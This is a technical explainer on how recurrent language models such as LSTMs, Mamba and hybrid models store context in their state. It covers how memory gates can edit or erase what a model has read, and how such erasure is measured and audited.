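# Editing and erasing what recurrent models retain through their memory gates

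## What a recurrent model retains, and which gates control it

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size array of numbers called its state. Each token changes the state, and the model predicts the next token from the current token and the state, with no other access to the earlier text. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead stores a separate entry for every token and uses all of them when predicting, so recurrent models need far less memory on long texts. Recurrent models have returned to large-scale language modelling since the Mamba architecture appeared in 2023, often combined with transformer layers.

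Memory gates are learned quantities that set how much of a recurrent model's state survives each token and how strongly that token enters the state. Someone may want a model to forget a remark in a conversation, an outdated fact or a document that should never have been in the training data. The model can hold such information in its state or in its weights, and memory gates directly control only what is in the state.

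### One array instead of a growing cache

In a transformer's attention layer, each token produces a key vector, a value vector and a query vector. The layer appends the key and the value to the KV cache. It then compares the query with every key in the cache, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax step) and outputs the weighted average of the values. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the cache as two matrices that gain a column with every token. After 10,000 tokens, each matrix has 10,000 columns, and column 4,312 belongs to token 4,312.

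A recurrent layer passes the same 10,000 tokens through one array. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) treats compressing context into a smaller state as a fundamental problem of sequence modelling. It argues that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress context at all, while a recurrent model is limited by what its state retains. In Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, Albert Gu later offered a rough analogy in which a transformer is like a database that stores every observation for later reference, and a recurrent model is like a brain with a finite memory that is always on.

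An operator who wants to remove a sentence can look up its rows in a database or its columns in a KV cache, but a recurrent state has no separate entries to look up. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff in which the layer gives up item-by-item access to its history in return for a memory of constant size.

### How one array holds many items

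Linear attention, the simplest of the modern recurrent layers, makes it easy to see how separate items end up in shared numbers. Take ordinary attention and drop the softmax. The output for a query q is then V(Kᵀq), where K and V are the matrices of all keys and values so far. By the rules of matrix algebra this equals (VKᵀ)q, so the layer can multiply the values and keys together first and has no need to keep them apart. As Irie and Gershman show, the product VKᵀ is a sum with one term per token, and the layer can build it up as it reads:

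Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  (write)

oₜ = Sₜqₜ  (read)

Here S is the state, o is the output and vₜkₜᵀ is a grid that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. The result is an associative memory. The key serves as an address, the value is what the layer stores there, and a query reads from whatever address it resembles. (Some papers write the state the other way up, with keys in the rows. The content is the same.)

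A small example shows how this storage works and how it fails when keys overlap. Each key has two numbers and each value has one. Storing the value 5 at the key (1, 0) and the value 3 at the key (0, 1) gives the state (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 5. Storing the value 2 at the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both of the others, changes the state to (6.2, 4.6). The query (1, 0) now returns 6.2 instead of 5, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 7.4 instead of 2. The state still contains all three items, but each of its two numbers combines contributions from two of them.

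*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) states that a read is free of interference from other stored items only if the query is orthogonal to all of their keys. The shape of the state limits how many keys can be mutually orthogonal. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the state has 16,384 entries but room for at most 128 such keys. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) note in *Gated Delta Networks* that collisions are inevitable beyond that point. The layer does not evict old items when this happens. The items gradually blur into each other, which makes it awkward to remove a single one later.

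### The general recurrence

Plain linear attention only ever adds. Later designs also let the old state fade or have parts of it removed, and nearly all of them fit one form:

new state = old state × transition + write

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Uₜ

The transition Aₜ determines what happens to everything already in the state, and the write Uₜ is what the current token adds. Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *LinQuant*, spell out both terms for the main families of current models:

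Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Λₜ(I − δβₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The transition is everything before the plus sign except the old state. Λₜ is the decay, either one factor for the whole array or a separate factor for each key channel. βₜ sets the strength of the write. The architecture fixes δ at 1 in delta-rule networks, which subtract the value already stored at a key before writing the new one, and at 0 in the rest. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, brought that subtraction into linear attention. In most delta-rule models the same βₜ appears on both sides of the plus sign, so one number controls both erasing and writing. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, use a separate gate for each.

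| Gate | Term it sets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate, or decay | Transition | Multiplies old state by a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Erase gate | Transition | Removes some or all of the value stored at one key |
| Write gate (input gate in an LSTM) | Write | Scales the new content as it enters |
| Step size Δ in Mamba | Both | Ties the decay of old state to the strength of the write |
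| Output gate | Neither | Scales what the layer reads out |

The same scheme covers the LSTM, a gated network from the 1990s. Its state is a vector, and each number in the vector has its own forget gate and input gate. In a model with many layers, each recurrent layer has its own state and gates (usually several sets, one for each "head"), and "the state" means all these states together.

Most current gates depend on the input. Gu and Dao explain why with a copying task in which the tokens to remember appear at random positions among filler. A recurrence that applies the same transition and the same write to every token cannot keep some tokens and skip others. If the gates depend on the token, the model can learn to write the relevant tokens strongly and skip the filler.

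By token n, the write Uᵢ made at token i has been multiplied by every later transition, so its contribution to the state is UᵢAᵢ₊₁⋯Aₙ. If the write gate is zero at token i, that token adds nothing to this layer's state, and if the decay factor is zero at any later token, everything written before that later token is erased. Intermediate gate values fade an item or, in delta-rule networks, mix it with others.

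An output gate acts after the memory update. According to *DeltaTrace* (2026), Gated DeltaNet, a widely used recurrent layer, first updates its memory using a retention gate and a write gate, then reads the updated memory with a query, and finally applies the output gate to the result. Closing the output gate therefore hides a record from the rest of the network while the layer still holds it, and the record becomes available again when the gate reopens. However, a layer's output feeds the layers above and, in an LSTM, the next token's gates, so an output gate can change later writes even though it doesn't change the current contents of its own layer's memory.

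### State and weights

A recurrent model retains information in its state and its weights. The state is short-lived. It usually starts at zero, accumulates information as the model reads, and is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. The weights are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed afterward. They hold what the model learned, including grammar, general knowledge such as the name of a country's capital, and occasionally a verbatim passage from a training document.

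Some papers call the state "fast weights", which can confuse newcomers. Schlag and colleagues describe a slow network that is trained once and then programs a fast network, whose weights change with every token. These fast weights are the state, and only the slow network's weights are weights in the usual sense.

Memory gates involve both the state and the weights, because the weights compute the gate values that act on the state. In Gated DeltaNet-2, for instance, the erase gate is σ(W_b x), where x is the layer's current representation of the token, W_b is a weight matrix and σ maps each result into the range from 0 to 1. An engineer can therefore interfere with a gate in two ways. Overwriting its value while the model is running affects only what the current state holds, while changing W_b alters how the gate behaves on every text the model reads from then on. It follows from the equations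 that overwriting gate values cannot delete a fact from the weights. At most, it can block the path by which that fact reaches the output, for as long as the override lasts.

### Editing, unlearning and deleting context

Making a model forget can mean several different tasks. Editing a fact means changing one thing the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, so that it names the new holder of an office, for example, in every later conversation. Telling the model about the new office-holder can also change its answer, but that information is held in the recurrent state and is lost when the state is discarded.

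Unlearning training data also concerns the weights. It aims to remove the influence of particular documents, perhaps because a person has withdrawn consent or the text is dangerous, and need not replace them with new facts. The obvious standard for comparison is a model trained without those documents. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) applies this standard literally, comparing every number in the model and the training algorithm's internal state with those from a reference run that excludes the records.

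Controlling or deleting context means editing the model's state without changing its weights. The aim is to remove something the model has read in the current session, or to limit its influence on what follows. Memory gates are the most direct tool for this task, which is also the one where "forgotten" is hardest to define.

### The forgotten diagnosis

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) gives the example of a physician who tells an AI assistant that a patient has a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia, then describes the patient's symptoms and history. Later tests rule out pneumonia, and the physician asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis but keep the rest of the discussion.

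One possible result is that the assistant no longer answers "pneumonia" when asked for the diagnosis. An instruction in the conversation might be enough to cause this. But the state may still contain the diagnosis, which may then affect the next summary of the case.

An observer who already suspects pneumonia may be able to detect the deleted record even if the assistant never mentions it. If the service exposes probabilities, the observer can check how likely the model is to answer "pneumonia" and compare this with the figure for similar conversations in which the diagnosis never came up. A higher probability points to the deleted record, and an unusually low one might too, since the deletion may have suppressed that word.

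The most demanding result of erasure is the state the same model would have reached from the same conversation without the target record, which here is the diagnosis. Ramesh calls this the never-stored state. This standard is strict because the diagnosis also affected how the model processed later text. Suppose the physician asked for a summary of the case before the test results came in. The request does not mention pneumonia, but the model processed it with a state that the diagnosis had already changed, so it computed different keys, values and gates than it otherwise would have. Subtracting the original write does not remove those later differences.

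These results can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. If the complete state matches the never-stored state, and the weights and arithmetic are the same, then the outputs also match and nobody who sees only the model can tell the difference. But an observer with a fixed set of questions may find no difference even when the states differ, and a better question might expose it. An assistant in the never-stored state may also mention pneumonia, because the symptoms are still in the conversation and a model that never read the diagnosis might well suggest it unprompted. A tester who only counted mentions of the word would wrongly record this as a failure.

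The definition also does not specify what to do with text that the assistant wrote in the meantime. Ramesh keeps all surviving messages unchanged, including the assistant's replies, and treats regenerating those replies as a separate and larger operation. If an earlier summary contains the word "pneumonia", the never-stored state contains it too unless somebody also deletes the summary. Software agents that work over long periods have this problem to a greater degree because they also write plans and notes. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) therefore distinguishes deleting a stored record from removing what the agent has derived from it.

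### Measuring what an edit costs and whether it holds

Setting the decay to zero for a single token would remove the diagnosis, along with the symptoms, the history and everything else in that layer's state. A test of erasure therefore needs to check what else was lost, as well as whether the target is gone.

Specificity is the degree to which an edit leaves other facts or records unchanged. To measure it for records in the context, testers place several records in one text, delete one and ask about the others. For a fact in the weights, they ask about neighbouring facts, such as the capitals of other countries after an edit to one country's capital. When records depend on each other, some of the other answers should change. If a physician ordered a drug because of a diagnosis, deleting the diagnosis should change some answers about the treatment, so a run that never included the diagnosis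 is a better reference than the model's old answers.

Side effects are changes in behaviour that has nothing to do with the target. The usual measure is the log probability the model gives to each token of an unrelated test passage. Scores on general benchmarks are another measure. A method may score well on specificity but badly on side effects, for example if the model answers every question about the retained records correctly but has become worse at writing ordinary prose.

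An edit is robust if it holds when somebody rephrases the question, adds more text or looks at probabilities as well as answers, whether they are trying to get around the edit or just using the model. The result depends on the person's access, which Ramesh divides into three levels. An extraction adversary can only ask for the deleted value. A candidate-scoring adversary has a particular value in mind and can get its probability under a fixed set of prompts. A privileged auditor can rebuild the never-stored state and compare it with the edited one, number by number. The common statistic for the candidate-scoring adversary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation with the record deleted scores higher than one that never contained it. An AUC of 0.5 means the adversary is guessing, and 1 means the scores separate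 the two kinds of conversation perfectly.

### Hybrid models have two memories

Many recurrent models now in use are hybrids, which interleave recurrent layers with fewer attention layers. This design aims to combine the efficiency of a fixed-size state with the exact recall of a cache. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the released examples. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announced five small open hybrids. The proportion of attention layers varies. Qwen3.5 follows every three recurrent layers with one attention layer, and Kimi Linear has 20 recurrent layers and seven attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The Granite models that Zeng and colleagues examine have only four attention layers out of 40.

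When a hybrid model reads a sentence, it stores entries in the KV cache of every attention layer and leaves a trace in the state of every recurrent layer. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) notes that the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear also keep a short convolution window, a small buffer of inputs from the last few tokens. Memory gates act only on the recurrent state. Even precise gate settings leave the sentence's entries in the KV cache, where attention can still read them.

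Editing only the cache also fails, because it leaves the recurrent state unchanged. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that runs game characters on a hybrid model and has to revise their memories without making the model reread everything. The system removes an outdated record's cache entries and continues from the existing recurrent state. Xu states that this is not exact forgetting, since attention can no longer read the record directly but the removal "does not uncompute its history". The recurrent state may still carry the record's influence. The remaining cache entries for later sentences may carry it too, because in the deeper layers the model computed them from activations that the record had already affected. This problem with later entries also occurs in pure transformers. In a hybrid, a complete deletion has to address the record's own cache entries,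 the later entries computed in its presence, the convolution windows and the recurrent state.

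## Forget and input gates in LSTMs

Each number in an LSTM's state has its own gates, so the effect of a single gate is easy to follow. Researchers call a number and its gates a unit. The LSTM language models of the 2010s typically had a few hundred to about a thousand units per layer, few enough for researchers to switch them off one at a time and see what the model could no longer do. Those experiments provide evidence on whether a forget gate can remove one item without affecting the rest.

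### One step of the cell

For each token, an LSTM layer receives a vector x that represents the token and a vector h, which is the layer's own output from the previous token. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard form of the update. For one unit it comes to six lines, leaving out an optional connection that lets the gates read the state directly:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)  (forget gate)

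iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)  (input gate)

zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + R_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)  (candidate content)

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ  (state)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + R_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)  (output gate)

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)  (output)

W, R and b are weights learned in training. σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps the candidate between −1 and 1.

Suppose a unit holds 0.8 and the next token produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.6. The unit keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its old value and adds 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30, so it now holds 0.42. With an output gate of 0.5, the rest of the network receives 0.5 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.20. An input gate of 0 would have left the unit at 0.72, and a forget gate of 0 would have left only −0.30.

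Even when the forget gate is 0, some of the old cell state's content can re-enter through the new write, because the candidate and the input gate both depend on hₜ₋₁, which the layer computed from that state. Resetting an LSTM completely therefore requires clearing both h and c.

### Why the original cell needed a forget gate

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 with input and output gates but no forget gate. The state update was cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ, which is the equation above with f fixed at 1. Earlier recurrent networks learned long-range connections very slowly because the training signal faded as it passed back through time. Keeping f at 1 let the signal pass through the state undiminished, and the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

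However, such a unit can only add to what it stores. Closing the input gate keeps new content out, but removing a stored 0.8 requires adding −0.8. If a unit adds 0.1 at every token, it reaches 100 after 1,000 tokens. At that point, tanh(100) and tanh(100.1) are both practically 1, so further small writes no longer change the output.

Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (*Learning to Forget*, 2000) traced failures on continuous input to this problem. Benchmarks at the time split the input into separate sequences, and the experimenter could reset the network at the end of each one. When Gers and colleagues ran the sequences together without marking the ends, every algorithm they tried failed, including the original LSTM. They added the forget gate so that a cell could learn when to reset itself, and the new version solved the continuous problems easily. The gate was therefore originally meant to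 empty a unit when its contents were no longer needed, which is cruder than picking out one record among several.

Other researchers have since measured how much an LSTM depends on each gate by fixing it at 1 and retraining the network. A forget gate of 1 never lets old content fade, an input gate of 1 writes every candidate at full strength, and an output gate of 1 always exposes the whole state. Greff and colleagues tested eight variants, including these three, on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music in 5,400 training runs. They found that the forget gate and the tanh applied to the state before it is read were the most critical components. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) kept only the forget gate in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, and their network did at least as well as the standard LSTM.

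Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) found an exception in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, where they used the state of a small LSTM to predict brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Predictions seemed if anything to improve without the forget gate, but became much worse without the output gate. Qian and colleagues suggest that the text was short enough for the network to manage without forgetting, which fits the original reason for adding the forget gate.

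During retraining, the other weights can compensate, so these results don't predict what happens when an operator overrides a gate in a trained model.

### How long a stored value lasts

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive a unit's retention time by assuming that nothing new enters it and that its forget gate stays at a constant value f. Each token then multiplies the stored value by f. After n tokens,

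cₙ = fⁿc₀ = exp(n ln f) c₀.

Since f is below 1, ln f is negative and the value decays exponentially. It has fallen to 1/e of its starting size, about 37%, when n ln f = −1. The retention time is therefore

T = −1/ln(f).

With no input, the forget gate f depends only on its bias b_f, so a designer can choose a time constant T and set b_f = −ln(exp(1/T) − 1).

| Forget gate f | Retention time T, in tokens | Tokens until less than 1% remains | Bias b_f |
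|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 459 | 4.6 |

When a forget gate's value is close to 1, small changes to it greatly affect how long the unit retains information. Lowering the value from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the retention time to about a tenth for everything the unit holds.

In real text the forget gate changes from token to token, and Mahto and colleagues estimate the retention time T from its average. That average is a poor guide to whether a particular item has survived. If a gate is at 1 for 99 tokens and at 0 for one, its average is 0.99 and the formula gives a T of 99.5 tokens, but the single 0 erases everything the unit held before it.

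### Giving units fixed retention times

Mahto and colleagues used the formula to build a language model whose units had assigned retention times. The model had three layers, with 1,150 units in each of the first two and 400 in the third. In the first layer, they gave half the units a retention time of 3 tokens and the other half 4. In the second, they drew the times from a distribution that put 80% of the units below 20 tokens and spread the rest into the thousands. The third layer learned its own retention times. They set each input-gate bias to the negative of the forget-gate bias, so that units that forget slowly also write weakly. They kept the biases fixed during training, but the gates could still respond to the text through their other weights.

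After training, the retention times estimated from the second layer's gates correlated strongly with the assigned ones. The model also predicted text slightly better than an ordinary LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, its perplexity was 59.69, compared with 61.40 for the ordinary LSTM. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The gain was largest for rare words.

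Mahto and colleagues then tested how long the content itself lasted by ablating a word in the input and tracking the resulting difference in the cell state over later tokens. This resembles comparing a state with the never-stored state, because the difference measures what remains of the word. The difference shrank quickly in groups of units with short assigned times and slowly in groups with long ones. A forget-gate bias thus controls how long traces of a word persist, as well as the gate values an engineer can read off.

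Under the distribution of retention times that Mahto and colleagues chose, old text does not simply fade away, because most units lose an item early but a few keep some of it for a long time. Statistical dependence between words in natural language falls off roughly as a power of the distance between them, much more slowly than an exponential. A mixture of many exponentials can reproduce this, and they show that the retention times must then follow an inverse gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long tail. With the shape they used (0.56), the average share of a stored value that remains after n tokens without new input is (n + 1) to the power −0.56. This is about 8% after 100 tokens and 2% after 1,000, whereas a single unit with a retention time of 20 tokens would keep less than 1% after 100.

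### The units that carry grammatical number

A verb in English has to agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". A recurrent model therefore has to retain the subject's number through the intervening words. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for where an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, keeps this information. They fixed one unit's activation at zero at a time and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

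Two of the 1,300 units stood out. Removing unit 776 cut accuracy on sentences like the one above from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Removing unit 988 cut accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between ("the boy near the cars greets the guy") from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing the plural unit (776) had little effect on sentences with singular subjects, nor did removing the singular unit (988) have much effect on those with plural subjects.

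The gates of these units behave much as if they had been designed by hand. At the subject, the forget gate falls and clears the old value, while the input gate opens if the subject has the grammatical number that the unit tracks. From then until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the intervening noun cannot overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The only exception is that the input gate stays slightly open for one token after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

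Much of this timing comes from a third unit, unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the verb and drops right after. Its exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units push their forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0. When its activity drops, the number units can update.

The model also stores number outside the two number units, which matter little when the verb follows the subject closely. Lakretz and colleagues could read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several tokens, until the next noun's number replaced it. They identified ten other units that track the number of the latest noun. Removing those ten together hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

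### Controllers and integrators

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) surveyed the second layer of the same model without choosing a grammatical feature in advance. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, split each at ", and", and fed the model the second half after either the real first half or one of 30 random passages. Any difference in a unit's activity during the shared second half had to come from the earlier text. In about 70% of the units the difference halved in under three words, and only about 13% took more than seven. When the split fell at a full stop instead, most units showed almost no dependence on the earlier text, so the LSTM had learned to discard much of its context at the end of a sentence.

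Chien and colleagues then examined how the slower units connect to other units' gates. They found nine densely interconnected units with especially strong connections to the forget and input gates of other units, and called them "controllers". Unit 1150 had more strong connections than any other unit in the layer. The researchers also identified ten "integrators", which had very long timescales but unremarkable connections.

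Switching off the nine controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word more than switching off nine random units. The difference was consistent across 100 batches of text (Cohen's d of −4.85, or almost five times the typical variation between batches), although this kind of d can be large even when the probabilities change little. The evidence on integrators is weaker. When Chien and colleagues averaged over all words, switching off integrators did less harm than switching off random units, and on the last word of a sentence it did only slightly more (d of −0.34).

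It is also unclear how general this organisation is. A character-level LSTM had controllers but no integrators at the centre of its connection map. In a smaller LSTM and in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, units with longer timescales did not have a larger number of strong connections. Editing a controller is still risky, because the change alters the gates of many other units at the next token and its side effects can spread well beyond the edited value.

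### Can clearing a unit delete an item?

The number units suggest that one could delete something from a recurrent state by finding the unit that holds it and setting that unit's forget gate to 0 for one token. In the example above, this would clear the stored "plural" from unit 776 without changing the values of the other 1,299 units at that moment.

Erasing information with a forget gate is specific only if the unit holds nothing else, because the gate multiplies the unit's whole value. Suppose a unit holds 0.9, of which 0.6 came from a patient's diagnosis and 0.3 from the symptoms. A gate of 0 removes both contributions and a gate of 0.5 reduces them to 0.3 and 0.15, so no setting removes the diagnosis and keeps the symptoms.

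The deletion is complete only if no other unit holds the item. Even for grammatical number it is incomplete, because the model also keeps a short-lived copy in other units. Number is a favourable case, since it is a single either-or feature that the model needs in nearly every sentence, which makes a dedicated unit useful. The same model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and only 1,300 units, so it cannot reserve a unit for each word, let alone for each diagnosis, name or date. It has to represent most content as patterns across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

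The experiments also did not test deletion, which would require overriding a forget gate at a chosen point in a text and then checking whether one item had gone and the others remained. Lakretz and colleagues and Chien and colleagues switched units off to see what depended on them, while Mahto and colleagues set the biases before training. According to the equations, the override would clear the unit, but clearing one of the two number units would also change how the other updates, because the two suppress each other through their gates. A gate override could not remove training data from the weights.

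### From LSTMs to linear recurrence

These findings about language models are now mostly of historical interest. Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023) explain in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* that transformers displaced recurrent networks because they train in parallel and handle long-range dependencies better. An LSTM has to process its training text in order, since each gate needs the output from the previous token. Newer recurrent language models, including delta-rule networks and state space models such as Mamba, mostly drop that dependence and make the state update linear.

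HGRN, a network built by Qin and colleagues, keeps the LSTM's forget gate but computes it from the current token's representation alone. The strength of the write is always one minus the forget value. In a billion-parameter version, perplexity was 4.14 with the forget gate and 57.42 without it. A fixed decay that ignored the input gave 4.84, so most of the benefit came from having decay at all, and a smaller part from letting it depend on the token. In a smaller six-layer model, the average forget value rose from 0.48 in the first layer to 0.91 in the last, where the median was 0.98. By the retention formula, a constant value of 0.98 corresponds to about 50 tokens.

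Computing the gates without the previous output also makes erasure easier to reason about. In an LSTM, old content can return to a cleared unit through hₜ₋₁. In a layer like HGRN's, a forget value of 0 removes everything the layer's own state held before that token, and the layer has no internal path that could bring it back. Old content can still return from the layers below, because their states were also computed from the earlier text and their outputs become this layer's input.

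## Decay and step size in state space models

In HGRN, the network by Qin and colleagues, a unit that keeps 90% of its old value writes the new one at 10% strength. Mamba couples forgetting and writing in a similar way. It is a state space model, a type of recurrent network whose update comes from an equation for a quantity that changes continuously over time. To apply this equation to text, the model assigns each token a length of time, called the step size, Δ. A longer step gives old content more time to fade and the current token more time to enter the state.

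### One number for decay and write

A Mamba layer works on many channels in parallel, and each channel has a small state of its own (16 numbers in the original Mamba). Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the update as

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ  (state)

yₜ = Cₜhₜ  (read)

Here x is the channel's input and h is its state. A is negative and stays fixed after training. B determines how the input spreads over the numbers in the state, much as a key does, and C acts like a query. The layer computes Δ, B and C from each token, and the softplus function keeps Δ positive. Since A is negative, the decay factor exp(ΔA) always lies between 0 and 1. Δ also multiplies the write.

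With A = −1, the numbers come out as follows:

| Step size Δ | Old state left after one token | Left after ten such tokens | Factor on the current token's write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | practically nothing | 3 |

Suppose one number in the state is 0.8 and the input from the current token is 0.5. With Δ = 0.1, the old value decays to 0.72 and the token adds 0.05, for a total of about 0.77. With Δ = 3, the old value decays to 0.04 and the token adds 1.5.

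An LSTM can clear a unit without writing anything to it, because its forget gate and input gate are separate. In Mamba, a step size Δ large enough to clear the state also writes the current token strongly, unless the layer computes a small B for that token. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, suspect that this coupling limits the model and suggest freeing B from Δ or adding another gate. An engineer overriding a running model can set the decay factor and the write factor independently, since they are separate numbers by the time the layer uses them.

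The decay factors multiply across tokens, so their exponents add. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) uses this to express what remains of an old write as exp(A × the sum of all later Δ). The average Δ is therefore a reliable guide to how much has survived, unlike the average forget gate of an LSTM. If A is −1 and Δ averages 0.01, a write shrinks to 0.005% of its original size after 1,000 tokens. To carry something that far, a channel needs a long run of steps with Δ near zero, and it can write almost nothing else during that run. A single token with Δ = 3 anywhere in the run cuts the stored content to 5%.

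### Why faster decay fades everything in a head

In the original Mamba, every channel has its own Δ and each number in a channel's state has its own A. Mamba-2, the 2024 successor, groups channels into heads and gives each head a single decay factor per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write the update for one head as

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, with αₜ = exp(−Δₜ exp(A))

The state h is now a grid of 128 by 64 numbers, B is a column of 128 and x is a row of 64. This is the associative memory of linear attention with a decay added, where B is the key, x is the value and C is the query. The same factor α multiplies all 8,192 numbers in the grid. Yarden and colleagues studied Nvidia's eight-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, which has 128 heads in each layer, so 128 decay factors control about a million numbers per layer.

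Raising the decay at some token therefore shrinks every earlier write in the head by the same proportion. In the small associative memory from the first section, which held three values in the state (6.2, 4.6), a decay factor of 0.5 changes the state to (3.1, 2.3), and every query returns half of what it did before. The stored items keep the same strength relative to each other. Mamba-2 rescales what it reads to a standard size before passing it on, which can undo part of a uniform fade, so the old items may remain readable until newer tokens have written over them.

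The original Mamba offers finer control, because an engineer can clear one channel without clearing the others. But each channel, like an LSTM unit, accumulates contributions from every token that wrote to it. Neither version can address a single stored item, whereas the erase gate of a delta-rule network can do so with a key.

### Overrides that made a model lose a chosen item

People tend to recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call primacy and recency. Airlangga and colleagues found the same pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B when they gave it lists of 8 to 128 short statements of the form "Mike likes Todd" and asked it to complete one of them.

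To find what supports recall of the first statement, they looked for channels that keep early content. For each channel, they multiplied the decay factors from the second token to the end of the list, which gives the share of the first token's write that survives. They counted a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its numbers kept at least 0.7 of that write. These channels clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17.

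Airlangga and colleagues then set the decay factors of these channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they applied the same override to an equal number of random channels. A smaller model, Mamba 1.4B, behaved similarly under a looser definition of long memory, although recall dropped less for lists of 32 statements, probably because the model already recalled the first statement poorly in lists that long.

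This is close to the deletion test missing from the LSTM studies, but it is only a mild test of specificity because at the first statement the channels hold almost nothing else that could be erased. The same override after 50 statements would clear what those channels held of all 50. The equations also leave some doubt about how the override worked. Airlangga and colleagues describe it as blocking early information from entering the channels, but a decay factor of zero clears what a channel held before the current token and leaves that token's own write in place. The override may instead have erased the subject of the statement before its object arrived.

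The latest items have gone through the fewest decay steps, so a model can recall them better than earlier ones without special channels. When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, recall fell at every position, especially for recent items.

They also measured Δ, because recall from the middle of the list was worse when all the statements used the same verb. On artificial sequences in which one token recurred at fixed intervals, the average Δ was smaller when the token recurred more often. According to the paper's abstract, repetition makes the model more likely to forget the items in the middle, but a smaller Δ means slower decay and weaker writing. If Δ explains the poor recall at all, the model more likely stored those items weakly than forgot them. The evidence is thin, because the captions of two plots disagree about the direction of the effect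 and this part of the study only measured Δ without changing it.

Yarden and colleagues changed Δ only while the model was reading one record. Their prompt named a person, listed a phone book and then asked for that person's number. The phone book had 150 entries for the Nvidia model and 400 for Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. Scaling up Δ at the ten digits of the correct number, in all layers, could bring recall close to perfect. Scaling it down at the same ten tokens could bring recall close to zero.

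In a second experiment, they put the word "target" in front of the right entry, which more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books. They then copied the Δ values for the ten digits from the marked prompt into a run on the same prompt without the mark. This raised accuracy nearly to the level of the marked prompt, and copying the unmarked values into the marked run removed the benefit.

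Of the overrides, shrinking Δ over a record comes closest to keeping chosen content out of the state. According to the update equation, it also protects what the state already holds, because a small Δ slows decay. But it only works while the model is reading the record, so it cannot remove a diagnosis that the state has already stored. Enlarging Δ to favor ten digits has the opposite side effect, fading all the older content in the head.

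Yarden and colleagues measured recall of the requested number. They did not report results for the other entries or for ordinary text, or whether traces of a suppressed number remained. Some traces probably would remain, because the layer's short convolution window mixes some of the record's content into the tokens just after it, and those tokens enter the state at their own, unreduced Δ.

### Changes that aim at general performance

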